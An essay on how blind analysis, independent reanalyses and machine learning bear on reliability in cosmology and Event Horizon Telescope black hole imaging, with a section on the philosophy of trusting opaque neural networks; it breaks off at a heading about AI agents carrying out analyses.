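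When a team changes its analysis after unblinding, the reason for the change matters more than its size. *KiDS-1000 Cosmology* (2020) reports that updating the estimated scatter in the data after unblinding moved S8 by less than 0.1 standard deviations. In *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2017), the first-year lensing paper, a similar update greatly improved a fit that had initially been poor. The correction may well have been right, but the team might not have looked for it if the fit had been good. Publishing the results from before and after such a change lets readers judge how much the conclusions depend on it.

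### Disguising data from a neural network

Conventional analyses reduce the sky to statistics that theorists can predict, so Muir and colleagues can calculate how to change each one to disguise the result. No such predictions are available for a network that takes whole maps as input. Muir and colleagues think disguising the pixels themselves is "probably impossible" without replacing the real images with simulated ones.

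A method of hiding the answer that was designed for simple statistics may fail with a neural network. In the simplest theory, raising σ8 by 10% strengthens the lensing correlations between pairs of points by 21% and those among triplets by 46%. Multiplying every galaxy's measured shape by 1.1 also strengthens the pair correlations by 21%, but it strengthens the triplet correlations by only 33% and makes the random noise in the shapes 10% larger. An analysis of pairs alone might not distinguish the altered catalogue from one with a higher σ8. For a network that also uses triplets and noise, the altered catalogue could fall outside the training distribution, and the network could return a meaningless answer. If its training included calibration errors of that size, the network could instead correct for the factor and reveal the true result, much as the survey's own calibration did in its first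 year.

Researchers could instead leave the maps unchanged and disguise the few numbers that a trained network produces when it compresses them. They would use simulations at two parameter settings to work out how far to shift each number. But they would have to finalize the compression network first, and anyone who could run the complete software on the original maps could still get the answer.

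Tuning on real data is harder to guard against because it can leak information even when nobody deliberately looks at a parameter value. Suppose ten networks perform equally well on simulations, but their estimates from real sky data scatter by half a standard deviation of the posterior. If their average is two standard deviations from the expected value, the closest of the ten will typically be only about 1.2 away. A researcher who picks that network removes much of the disagreement, and a test on simulations would not detect it. Choosing the network only by its performance on simulations, or averaging all ten, avoids this. The same risk applies to an AI agent that can see the real data while it designs the analysis.

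SimBIG, the galaxy-clustering project, ran into this kind of scatter when equally good networks gave different results for the real survey. To address it, Pierre and colleagues used the observation itself to train a transformation. They set its strength by how closely the networks' results matched rather than by the parameter values, which reduces the risk of steering the answer. But the real data still helped shape the method, so it was not blind in the strict sense of fixing everything beforehand.

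Many simulation-based analyses also reuse data that earlier teams have unblinded. Jeffrey and colleagues and Williamson and colleagues both reanalysed the Dark Energy Survey's third-year lensing data, for which a conventional S8 was already public. Hiding the output of new software doesn't remove researchers' knowledge of a published value. Williamson and colleagues also found a software bug after seeing their result, but their paper reports how far the correction moved the posteriors, so readers can allow for it.

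### Contests with hidden parameters

Contest organizers can hide the answer more securely because they create the data. In the Beyond-2pt challenge, the organizers gave research teams artificial galaxy catalogues and kept the cosmological parameters secret until the teams had submitted their estimates. Krause and colleagues describe the first round in *A Parameter-Masked Mock Data Challenge for Beyond-Two-Point Galaxy Clustering Statistics* (2024). The entries included methods based on empty regions, distances between neighbouring galaxies, whole density fields and SBI, and several recovered the parameters without bias.

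The first phase of the FAIR Universe weak-lensing challenge worked the same way. A contest with a public ranking can also leak information about the hidden answers, because entrants who submit repeatedly learn from their scores. Luck inflates the winner's score even when nobody does this. If 20 entries are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be almost 1.9 standard deviations above a typical one. Scoring the finalists once on new data removes this advantage.

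When organizers reveal the parameters, the teams learn whether they were right, as LIGO's scientists did when they opened the envelope that disclosed their secret injection. Unblinding a real survey only shows researchers what their own analysis found. A contest can therefore test accuracy, which blinding a real survey cannot, but only on simulated skies.

### Errors that blinding leaves in place

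Klein and Roodman write that blind analysis solves "one and only one problem", the influence of the experimenter's expectations. Suppose the researcher in the 100-measurement example adds a secret offset of 0.4 to the result and sees 1.19 ± 0.10. The network passes SBC, expected coverage and TARP, and the readings scatter as the simulator predicts. The researcher fixes the method, removes the offset and publishes 0.79 ± 0.10. The instrument reads 0.3 too high, so the published answer is still three standard deviations from the correct one.

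Blinding also removes one clue that something is wrong. In an open analysis, a researcher who expected 0.50 would have seen 0.79 and looked for a fault. That way of finding errors is unreliable because it works only when the expectation is right and the result looks wrong. The researcher could instead make measuring a reference object of known value a condition of unblinding. That check would find the offset whatever answer they expected.

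## Comparing independent analyses: the black hole images

A second analysis can reveal a fault that blinding does not remove, but only if it does not have the same fault. The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT), a network of radio observatories on several continents, is a well-documented example. In 2019 the EHT collaboration published an image of a glowing ring around M87*, the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87, about 55 million light years away. Other researchers have since reanalysed the public data, and some found no ring.

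### Why many images fit the same data

Theory predicts that the hot gas around a black hole should look like a bright ring with a dark centre, called the shadow. The smallest angle a telescope can resolve is roughly the wavelength it observes divided by its diameter. At the EHT's wavelength of 1.3 millimetres, a dish as wide as the Earth could distinguish details of about 21 microarcseconds, roughly the width of a human hair seen from 1,000 kilometres away.

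The EHT reaches this resolution by combining the signals from pairs of distant telescopes. Any image is a sum of striped patterns, and each pair measures the strength and position of the stripes with one spacing and direction. If astronomers measured every pattern, they could add them up to recover the image exactly. But only seven observatories, at five sites, observed M87* in 2017. As the Earth rotated each night, each pair measured different patterns, but most patterns still went unmeasured.

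A row of four pixels can show why this matters. Suppose their true brightnesses are 3, 2, 1 and 2. The telescopes measure the total (8), the first pixel minus the third (2) and the second minus the fourth (0). They do not measure the alternating pattern +1, −1, +1, −1, so adding any amount of it leaves all three measurements unchanged. The images 4, 1, 2, 1 and 2, 3, 0, 3 therefore fit the data as well as the true one. The last image has two bright spots with a dark gap between them, and longer observations with the same telescopes could not rule it out.

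Imaging programs choose among such images by adding assumptions, for example that brightness is never negative and usually varies smoothly. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) stress in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that researchers must control the bias these assumptions introduce, or the image may only confirm what they expected.

### Four teams and one ring

In *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV*, Akiyama, Alberdi and colleagues (2019) report that four teams first made images of the black hole without seeing one another's work, and that all four found a ring. Some teams used CLEAN, an established method that builds up an image from bright points. Others used regularized maximum likelihood, which looks for an image that fits the data and also scores well on properties such as smoothness.

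In a second stage, the researchers ran the programs with many settings on artificial data made from known images and kept the settings that recovered those images. According to Doboszewski and Elder, the test images included a ring, a crescent, a disc and a pair of blobs, so settings that turned everything into a ring would have done badly. With the chosen settings, the real data produced a ring on all four nights. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. I* (2019) gives its diameter as 42 ± 3 microarcseconds.

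The images also had bright spots on the ring, but these moved when the researchers changed the program or its settings, so the collaboration treated them as artefacts. In the four-pixel example, every image that fits the data has a first pixel brighter than the third, but the second can have any brightness from 0 to 3. Trying different methods can show which features the measurements determine, but this can fail if all the methods are biased towards the same kind of image.

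### An image without a ring

M87 has a long jet of fast-moving matter, well known from observations at longer wavelengths but missing from the EHT image. In *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2022), Miyoshi, Kato and Makino made their own image from the public data and found a jet and a core with three bright features, but no ring. They attributed the EHT's ring to gaps in the data combined with a narrow field of view, the area where the imaging program is allowed to place light. A 2024 follow-up with the same main title states that their image is more consistent with the data than the ring is, and suggests that the rings other groups have found have the same origin.

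The better fit is weak evidence, because many images fit these data and a program that can place light over a larger area can match the noise more easily. The argument about other groups is harder to dismiss, because the four teams all used data with the same gaps. If those gaps tend to produce a ring about 40 microarcseconds wide, all four could have found one that wasn't there. The artificial data are a partial answer, because they had the same gaps and the chosen settings could still recover discs and blobs.

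The collaboration rejected the criticism in a statement on its website and pointed to outside groups that had recovered a ring. But if gaps in the data produced the ring, recovering it again from the same data does not show that it is real.

### The 2026 reanalysis

*Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87* (Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues, November 2026) presents a new analysis that addresses the field of view and another weakness of the data, calibration. The air above each telescope delays the radio waves by an unknown, rapidly changing amount, which shifts the measured position, or phase, of the stripes.

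Astronomers can cancel these shifts by combining three telescopes. Suppose the errors at telescopes A, B and C are 40°, −25° and 10°. The error for each pair is the difference between its two telescopes:

A–B: 40 − (−25) = 65°

B–C: −25 − 10 = −35°

C–A: 10 − 40 = −30°

These add up to zero, so the sum of the three measured phases equals the sum of the three true ones. Certain ratios cancel errors in signal strength in the same way. Lai and colleagues use a single set of such quantities, called closure invariants. At any moment, seven telescopes form 21 pairs and measure 42 numbers, a strength and a phase for each pair. There are 13 unknown errors (seven in strength and six in relative phase), which leaves 29 numbers that do not depend on them. Errors that belong to a pair rather than to a single telescope do not cancel.

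Their program, GenDIReCT, uses a diffusion model to turn random noise into images step by step. They trained it mainly on small photographs of everyday things such as animals and vehicles, each paired with the closure invariants the EHT would have measured for it. When they give the program the real invariants, it generates 4,096 candidate images, and a second network merges these into one that fits the data. They repeated this about 300 times for each dataset and took the median brightness of each pixel. Because the training images also included some simple shapes, including rings, the researchers retrained the program without them and found no significant difference.

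They analysed observations from four dates in 2017, two in 2018 and two in 2021. For each date they used square fields of view 128, 225 and 450 microarcseconds wide. According to their account of Miyoshi's work, an elongated spot should replace the ring once the field is more than about 120 microarcseconds across. Instead, all eight dates gave a ring, with an average diameter of 42.2 ± 1.5 microarcseconds. On the best date of each year, the field of view made no difference.

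Some reconstructions from poorer data were less clearly rings. The results were most ambiguous for 25 April 2018, when the Large Millimeter Telescope in Mexico was missing. But no other shape was more common than the ring, or fit the data better, in any field of view. Miyoshi's group had demonstrated the field-of-view effect on data from 5 April 2017, and Lai and colleagues suspect that those data were too sparse or too poor to decide the question.

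They also found evidence that supports the critics' general concern. One of the collaboration's programs starts from a blurred spot 40 microarcseconds wide, about the size of the ring. When they started it from spots 80 to 120 microarcseconds wide, false copies of the source appeared in the image. GenDIReCT does not need a starting image.

The later observations are probably better evidence than the new program that the ring is not an artefact of gaps in the coverage. A telescope in Greenland joined in 2018 and improved the north-south coverage, and two more observatories joined in 2021. The ring stayed almost the same size even though these additions changed the gaps.

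Other sources provide a further check. The EHT observed the quasar 3C 279 in between its observations of M87* on the same nights. Thyagarajan, Lai and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards independent event horizon imaging of the supermassive black holes* that GenDIReCT finds three separate components in 3C 279 and the two bright edges of a jet in the galaxy Centaurus A. Both results agree with the collaboration's images. They show that neither the telescopes nor the program turns everything into a ring, although the comparison isn't perfect because the gaps in the data depend on where a source is in the sky.

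Thyagarajan and colleagues set their validation criteria before applying GenDIReCT to real EHT data. In a blind test, it recovered the source in seven of eight artificial datasets. The researchers did not change the program after seeing its results for M87*, but they had known since 2019 what the published ring looked like.

### Features that depend on the method

Lai and colleagues also fitted an adjustable crescent and some extra blobs of light to the same closure invariants. This model assumes a ring, so the fit is not evidence that one exists, but it can test the ring's properties. The table gives the range of results over the eight dates.

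| Property | GenDIReCT images | Fitted crescent |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter (microarcseconds) | 39.9 to 43.3 | 40.5 to 43.9 |
| Width of the ring (microarcseconds) | 11 to 36 | 5.0 to 8.5 |
| Direction of the brightest side | 143° to 206° | 87° to 204° |
| Unevenness around the ring (0 = even, 1 = all on one side) | 0.20 to 0.43 | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| Brightness of the centre relative to the ring | 0.002 to 0.27 | 0.12 to 0.28 |

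The diameters agree well, but the widths do not overlap. CLEAN images have another width because astronomers blur them by 20 microarcseconds. Lai and colleagues conclude that the width and the central brightness probably do not reflect the real source. The unevenness also varied between days and methods.

On the best date of each year, the images and the crescent agree on the direction of the brightest side to within two degrees. But for 6 April 2017, which has sparser coverage, the images give 148° and the crescent gives 87°. The change of roughly 40° between the best dates of 2017 and 2018 is therefore more credible than the smaller changes within 2017. Lai and colleagues attribute the larger change to turbulence in the gas.

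Even the diameter may have a shared error. Blurring can shift a ring's apparent diameter by an amount that depends on the ring's width, and the researchers did not correct for this. The ±1.5 is the spread between dates, so it would not include an error that was the same on every date.

### A sharper ring

The programs in the 2019 analysis made only general assumptions about what an image should look like. PRIMO, a machine learning method that researchers applied to the 2017 data in 2023, uses simulations of black holes. Doboszewski and Elder explain that its developers extracted the most common patterns from 30,720 simulated images of hot gas near a black hole. The program finds the combination of those patterns that best fits the measurements. The resulting image of M87* is about twice as sharp as the original.

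The extra sharpness comes from links between coarse and fine detail in the simulations. In the four-pixel example, the measured difference of 2 corresponds to the pattern +1, 0, −1, 0. Suppose that in every simulation the alternating pattern is half as strong as this one. A program that had learned this link would add +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and return 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, turning the gradual peak into a single bright pixel on an even background. This would be correct if real black holes had the same link, but the telescopes have not measured that link.

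PRIMO's developers tested how much the training images mattered and found that versions trained on simulated black holes with one spin could still reconstruct simulated images of black holes with other spins. Related work replaced the black hole simulations with patterns from random blobs and also reconstructed images accurately, though it needed more patterns. These results make it less likely that the ring comes from the simulations rather than the data. They give weaker support for the fine detail, and the developers also published a version of the image blurred to the EHT's normal resolution.

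Doboszewski and Elder point out that PRIMO's agreement with the 2019 image is not straightforward confirmation either. PRIMO uses the same data, and its developers scaled the simulations to a black hole mass based partly on the 2019 result.

### A spin for Sagittarius A*

Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, is harder to image than M87* because its gas changes noticeably within an hour. The collaboration published an image of it in 2022, again without relying on black hole simulations. But researchers need simulations to infer physical properties, such as its spin, from the data.

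In *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope. III*, Janssen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to estimate these properties directly from the telescope measurements, without first making an image. They trained their software, Zingularity, on 252,000 artificial observations of Sagittarius A*. When they applied it to real data from 2017, it estimated a spin of about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 is the maximum, and a spin axis pointing roughly towards us. The gas appeared to orbit in the same direction as the black hole spins.

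For its 2022 analysis, the collaboration tested its simulations against eleven observational constraints: five from the EHT's data on the structure of the source, four from other observations, and two on how much the source varies. Doboszewski and Elder recount that none of the standard simulations satisfied all eleven, though two satisfied the nine that did not concern variability. Six simulations with less conventional physics satisfied all eleven at first, but each failed at least one in longer runs. The collaboration could not tell whether the physics was incomplete or a constraint was wrong. For M87*, by contrast, a clear class of simulations reproduces the observations.

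A posterior from Zingularity gives the probability of each spin, assuming that one of the simulated black holes, or something in between, describes the real one. If none does, a narrow posterior may show only which simulation looks most similar. Variability is a particular concern. Most of the simulations vary more in brightness than the real source does, and Janssen and colleagues found that their network uses changes in polarization during the observation to estimate the spin and tilt. Like the changes in brightness, these depend on how the simulated gas moves.

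Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that the real data gave wider posteriors than simulated data did, which they attribute to missing physics and gaps in the range of simulations. The network could not classify the gas as having either a strong, orderly magnetic field or a weak, turbulent one, the two types it had learned to recognize. They take this as a sign that the real gas may fit neither type.

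They also trained a network on simulations based on an alternative theory of gravity in which the black hole does not rotate. This network gave similar values for the other properties, and the team notes that brightness measurements from the two kinds of simulation look much alike. Most of the evidence for the spin therefore has to come from polarization. The alternative simulations did not include polarization, so the similar results do not show that a non-rotating black hole fits all the data equally well.

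### How the spin network did in tests

A companion paper, *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope. II* (2025), reports the team's own validation tests. On new examples from the simulations used for training, the Sagittarius A* network had typical errors of about 10%. The team then tried simulations from a different program, as cosmologists test a network on another group's simulated universes.

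| Test source | True spin | Was this spin in the training set? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M87* | 0 | Yes | Close to the truth |
| M87* | −0.6 | No | Several separate peaks, with the truth inside the posterior |
| Sagittarius A* | 0.94 | Yes | Close, with small errors in other properties |
| Sagittarius A* | −0.1 | No | About −0.9, with the wrong magnetic field, temperature setting and tilt |

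A negative spin means that the gas orbits against the black hole's rotation. Janssen and colleagues traced the last failure to the limited set of training simulations. The measurements happened to resemble those from a training example with very different properties, and the network gave that example's properties instead. The researchers suggest that a better network would either have told the two apart or shown the ambiguity in its posterior.

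Both problems arose at spins between the training values. The published spin for Sagittarius A*, 0.8 to 0.9, also lies between two training values, 0.5 and 0.94. Four tests are too few to give an error rate, but they do not support much confidence in such a narrow range.

Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence here because the team selected partly for consistent results. They trained each design three times and kept only designs whose three versions gave results within 10% of each other, including on the real data. Even so, two of the accepted networks, which differed only in how long they had trained, disagreed about the tilt. One put it at about 162°, which would mean the gas orbits clockwise on the sky, and the other at 29°, which would mean it orbits anticlockwise. The team preferred the first because other instruments had observed clockwise motion.

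Reinhard Genzel, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on Sagittarius A*, told the news site Live Science in 2025 that artificial intelligence is "not a miracle cure", and was concerned that poor data could have biased the result. Janssen's team included realistic instrument and atmospheric errors in the training data, and the posteriors did not visibly change when the team used data with additional calibration. This is evidence against one kind of data problem, but it does not show that the gas was simulated correctly.

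Other studies provide some support for a high spin. Janssen and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.90 ± 0.06 from X-ray and radio observations, which assumes that the black hole produces an outflow, and a value of 0.94 for the best simulation in an earlier EHT analysis. But that simulation's electron temperature parameter is 160, while Zingularity's estimate is about 14. Another analysis favors gas that orbits against the spin. A high spin is plausible, but the studies that support it differ on much of the physics used to infer it.

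### What agreement can establish

Suppose each of two imaging methods always produces a ring when the source is a ring, and has a 10% chance of producing one when it isn't. If their errors are independent, both will produce a false ring only 1% of the time, so two rings favour a real ring by 100 to 1. If the errors come entirely from gaps in data that both methods use, the methods will always make the same mistake, so the evidence stays at 10 to 1 after the second ring.

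Two analyses may be independent with respect to one possible error but not another. When comparing them, it is useful to ask whether both rely on the assumption being doubted.

| Comparison | What differs | What both sides share |
|---|---|---|
| The four teams of 2019 | People, programs and settings | Telescopes, data and gaps |
| 2017 with 2018 and 2021 | Observations, some telescopes and some gaps | Most telescopes and the early data processing |
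| GenDIReCT with the collaboration's images | People, programs and assumptions about images | Public data and the procedure for measuring the ring |
| PRIMO with the 2019 image | Program and assumptions about images | The 2017 data and, in part, the black hole's mass |

Thyagarajan and colleagues describe their approach as independent in its team, methods and observables. The claim about observables needs qualification, because closure invariants carry the same information as older closure quantities, which the collaboration had already used alongside calibrated data. GenDIReCT does not depend on calibrating each telescope, but it cannot detect faults in the recorded signals that do not cancel in the closure invariants.

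The agreement on the black hole's mass is weaker evidence than the agreement on its diameter. To convert a diameter into a mass, researchers divide by a factor of about 11, which the collaboration obtained from simulations. Lai and colleagues used that factor without calibrating it for their own method, and found a mass of 6.5 ± 0.5 billion times that of the Sun. If the factor is wrong, both mass estimates are wrong in the same direction.

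The speeds of stars near the centre of M87 provide a more independent check, because astronomers measured them with different telescopes and at different wavelengths. They imply a mass of 6.6 billion Suns and a ring about 43 microarcseconds wide, close to what the EHT found. However, a similar measurement using gas implies 3.5 billion Suns and a ring of about 23 microarcseconds, so the EHT's ring could not match both. The EHT would have struggled to resolve the smaller ring, so it could hardly have confirmed the gas value. But if the gas value were right, the image should have shown something close to a blurred spot instead of a ring nearly twice as wide.

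## Whether a method must be understood to be trusted

The astronomers who compared black hole images judged each imaging program by its results, without needing to follow how a diffusion model turned random noise into a ring. In practice, nobody could have followed it. Philosophers call such a method epistemically opaque, a term Paul Humphreys introduced in 2004 for computer simulations in which most steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification". A neural network can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret. Anyone with a copy can read every number in it and repeat any of its multiplications, but there may be millions of them, and no one can say what general rule about galaxies they represent together.

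A method's opacity could matter for two reasons. Scientists might be unable to tell whether its output is reliable, or they might have reliable output and still not understand why the world is the way the output describes.

### Trust based on a track record

People can sometimes measure reliability without any understanding. Suppose a classifier is right about a share a of all objects of some kind, and about a share s of N randomly chosen test objects. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the two shares differ by δ or more:

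P(|s − a| ≥ δ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nδ²)

With 10,000 test objects, the chance that a classifier's accuracy on the test differs from its true accuracy by two percentage points or more is at most 0.07%. This bound doesn't depend on how the classifier works. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain the conditions for such guarantees in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. The test objects must be held-out examples from the same distribution as the objects the classifier will be used on later.

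Durán's *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* develops this idea into a general view, computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time, and they can establish this without examining its inner workings. Durán lists three kinds of evidence: technical checks such as validation, a connection to established scientific knowledge, and acceptance after open debate among scientists.

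Durán uses a face classifier to explain why the first kind is not enough. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs, 730 of them of people convicted of or wanted for crimes. It told the two groups apart with about 95% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the labels and trained it again, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had not just memorized the photographs. Durán argues that this still wouldn't justify calling anyone a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the classifier had no connection to any accepted research on them.

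A good record in one place may also not carry over to another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

Humphreys has objected that some errors are so bad that a single one should count against an algorithm, however rare they are. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) argues that what matters is how often an algorithm errs. This view is easier to accept for a catalogue of a million galaxies than for a measurement of the universe, where the network has only one real case to get right.

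Grote and colleagues object instead that Durán's approach relies partly on a history of proper use and on expert judgement, which presupposes a field that already knows how to use these tools well. Machine learning is changing the standards of the fields that adopt it, so the approach may take for granted some of what it is meant to establish. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, want to extend Durán's approach because they think assessing reliability requires considering the people who use a system and the ethical stakes.

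### The link between a network and the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks link uncertainty, rather than opacity, is the main limit on understanding. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to describe. The face classifier has a great deal of it, while a network that recognizes asteroid trails has very little, because astronomers already know why an asteroid leaves a curved streak in a long exposure.

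The 100-measurement example supports Sullivan's emphasis. The trained network is completely transparent, since it only multiplies the average reading by a fixed number and reports a fixed width. Knowing this does not help if the instrument reads too high, because the fault is in the link between the readings and θ.

Sullivan's critics accept this for a weak sense of understanding, but not for the kind that lets a scientist explain something. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes networks that predict the weather from conditions at two earlier times and background information on terrain and sunlight. A forecaster could rely on these networks every day without knowing why a storm formed.

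Doboszewski and Elder summarize a reply by Helen Meskhidze that draws on cosmology. Cosmologists often use networks alongside simulations of how matter clumps under gravity. The simulations already contain the relevant physics in a form that people understand, and Meskhidze argues that the networks can add to that understanding even though they are opaque. Her argument is persuasive for an emulator, because people know the equations behind it. It is less persuasive for the network that estimated the universe's matter share from a single galaxy, because nobody could easily tell what that network had learned.

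### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Scientists have long relied on instruments they did not understand. Galileo improved his telescopes before anyone had an adequate theory of how lenses bend light. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that this precedent does not cover neural networks, because they lack what makes instruments reliable.

A thermometer works because heat makes mercury expand, so once people have found the conditions under which it behaves consistently, they can rely on it even if they can't explain the expansion. A simulation has no such physical connection to its subject, but its programmers can justify the equations and approximations they chose, and they know roughly when these apply. A network's rules come from training. No physical process connects them to the network's subject, and nobody derived them from established principles.

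Duede also considers treating a network as an expert. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician vouches for it, but this is reasonable only because someone has checked the proof. Even if a network has reasons for its output, no one can examine them.

Duede holds that scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but that the justification must be of a new kind. Duede suggests it may come from studying networks through observation and experiment, as scientists study nature. Grote and colleagues point out that Duede leaves this kind of justification largely undescribed. Astronomers have arguably started to supply such a justification, because coverage tests, injections and trials on another group's simulations are all experiments on a network.

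### Models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, for high-stakes decisions at least, people should stop trying to explain opaque models and build interpretable ones from the start. An explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica built a model that reproduced its scores and was biased against Black defendants. Rudin replied that the journalists' model did not prove COMPAS worked the same way.

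Interpretable models take more expert effort to build, but Rudin denies that they are generally less accurate. The evidence from physics is mixed. Doboszewski and Elder cite particle physicists who expect a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, and astronomers whose interpretable models produced catalogues of star clusters about as good as existing ones. The star cluster result is limited support for Rudin's view because the existing catalogues came from conventional methods, not an opaque network. The conventional formula for the masses of galaxy clusters, which anyone can read, outperformed a neural network on clusters from an unfamiliar simulation, but only after researchers had refitted the formula.

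A readable model also lets scientists predict some of its failures. The review *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) gives the example of Newton's law of gravity. The force is proportional to 1/r², so a reader can see that the formula will give absurd results as the distance r approaches zero. To discover the same failure in an opaque network, researchers would have to think of testing it at very small distances.

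### Conditions for relying on an opaque method

Doboszewski and Elder think opaque methods can be reliable in the right setting, and propose four conditions. The first two apply everywhere. The third applies where scientists have already explored by other means and have benchmarks, and the fourth applies where there are no benchmarks. Their simple case is the network that Kruk and colleagues used to find asteroid trails in Hubble images.

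| Condition | What it requires | The asteroid network |
|---|---|---|
| Varied training data | Examples of a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities | Asteroid trails, plus cosmic rays, satellites and distorted galaxies |
| Bias tracking | Continued study of the biases that design choices introduce | Researchers measured its misses and false alarms on held-out examples |
| Benchmarks | Tests in explored territory before anyone relies on the results | Labels from volunteers |
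| Agreement | The same results from independent methods | Inspection by researchers and, for 670 trails, known orbits |

The network passes this test. If a trail lies exactly where a known asteroid should have been, it is hard to see how understanding the network's inner workings would strengthen the case that the trail is real. The test favours the network, however, because Doboszewski and Elder partly derived the first three conditions from this example.

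The checks justify believing that most of the accepted trails are asteroids, but they don't show how common faint asteroids are. Researchers looked at the trails that the network flagged but not at every image in which it found nothing, and it had missed 42% of the trails in held-out examples. To estimate how common faint asteroids are, an astronomer would need to measure the misses separately, for example with injected trails.

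Doboszewski and Elder apply the conditions strictly elsewhere. They say the one-galaxy network fails the first condition. They also advise against trusting details in the sharpened image of M87* that are finer than the telescopes can resolve, because no independent method can check them. In their view, the most worrying opacity in this field is in the simulations of gas around Sagittarius A*. The mismatch between these simulations and the observations remains unexplained, and any network trained on the simulations has the same problem.

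### Unexplored territory

A serious objection to relying on a track record is that discoveries come from outside the range of objects on which the method was tested. Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies once the new objects come from a different distribution. If rare objects make up 1% of the test, a classifier that is right about every ordinary object and wrong about every rare one scores 99%, but it would misclassify the objects that could be a discovery.

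Networks can also succeed for reasons that do not hold in new cases. Grote and colleagues describe a classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. *Simple lessons from complex learning* reports on a network trained on simulations of how cosmic structure grows. The simulations started with ripples in which matter moves along the direction of the wave, and the network failed completely when the researchers gave it starting conditions in which all the movement was sideways. Under standard theory, the universe is not expected to have begun that way, so the failure may never matter in practice. But a network that had learned the general law of gravity should have worked in both cases.

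A longer track record in the same domain would not remove the difficulty. Duede notes that training often produces many networks that score equally well on test data but behave differently in use. The SimBIG team found this when it applied its networks to a real galaxy survey. Because the networks are opaque, researchers cannot tell which ones will generalize by inspecting them.

One reply is that the objection would also apply to traditional theories. Before 2015, no one had tested general relativity in gravity as strong and fast-changing as that of two merging black holes, yet LIGO's scientists relied on it to interpret their first signal. Gambhir and colleagues treat machine learning models as no different in principle from traditional ones, except in size. This is partly right, since a theory that everyone can read may still fail in new conditions. But size matters a good deal, because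 physicists could work out what general relativity predicted for a merger and which observations would contradict it, and they cannot do that by reading a large network.

Others reply that a network may only need to suggest a discovery. According to Grote and colleagues, it does not matter where a hypothesis came from if later scientific work supports it. Hogg and Villar take the same view of candidate objects that astronomers can observe again, but a measurement of dark energy cannot be followed up in this way.

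For such measurements, the best available answer is Doboszewski and Elder's fourth condition. They would give little weight to a detection that rested mainly on machine learning, unless there was independent evidence or a separate argument that the method was reliable. Accepting this condition means conceding most of the objection, because an opaque method can then contribute evidence in unexplored domains but cannot establish a claim on its own.

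### When an explanation is needed

Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to demand interpretable or explainable methods when their conditions are met. Gambhir and colleagues hold that every scientific use requires some of both. They define interpretability as the ability to understand a model's structure, and explainability as the ability to connect what it has learned to existing knowledge. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Gambhir and colleagues count testing a model in different limits and noise levels as part of explaining it, and Doboszewski and Elder would call much of that benchmarking.

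In practice, the need depends on the job. An emulator can be a black box if it reproduces a known simulator and its users know where it stops being accurate. An unexplained anomaly is different. Suppose an algorithm that searches for short formulas is given data on planetary motion and returns this expression for the gravitational energy of a planet:

V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³

The first term is Newton's, where G is the gravitational constant and M and m are the masses of the Sun and the planet. The second is unexpected. A physicist of Newton's time could blame the algorithm for producing too complicated a formula, lose confidence in the result, or conclude that Newton's theory was incomplete.

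The physicist could run the same search on artificial data that obey Newton's law exactly, to see whether the extra term still appears, and then compare α across planets. General relativity adds a 1/r³ term to the energy equation for an orbit, and the term's size depends on the planet's angular momentum, so α should vary between planets in a predictable way. None of these checks would be possible if the term were hidden inside a network that only predicted positions slightly better than Newton's law does.

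Researchers who already have an opaque network can try to explain it afterwards. One popular tool is the Shapley value, which divides a prediction among the inputs. With two inputs, A and B, the share of A is

φ_A = ½ × [(f(A) − f(none)) + (f(A, B) − f(B))]

where f is the network's average prediction when it knows only the inputs in brackets. Say a network estimates the universe's matter share at 0.30 with no information, 0.34 from a galaxy's stellar mass, 0.32 from its heavy elements and 0.40 from both. Stellar mass then gets ½ × (0.04 + 0.08) = 0.06 of the increase and heavy elements get 0.04. These values describe how the network uses its inputs. They would be exactly the same if the simulator had the relation between stellar mass and matter share wrong.

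Other tools have similar limits. Saliency maps mark the pixels to which an output is most sensitive, but those pixels may not have caused the output. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, and the result can depend on how the user varies that input. A probe is a small model that tests whether a network's internal numbers contain some quantity, such as a particle's mass. It can find a quantity that the network doesn't use, or miss one because the probe was poorly trained. Grote and colleagues add that explanation methods can contradict one another and that people can deliberately fool them.

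These tools are still useful for catching a shortcut that a person would recognize, such as the snow behind the wolves. Gambhir and colleagues also credit interpretable networks with some new insights in cosmology, such as how clumps of dark matter get their structure. But they say that explaining a network has "not yet" taught particle physicists anything novel.

They recommend that researchers decide in advance how they will use an explanation, as they would decide the rules of a blind analysis. If a jet tagger turns out to rely on the expected inputs, this shows only that it fits prior beliefs. If it relies on something unexpected, the researchers could call that a bug or a discovery, so they should decide how to tell the two apart before they look.

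## When an AI agent carries out the analysis

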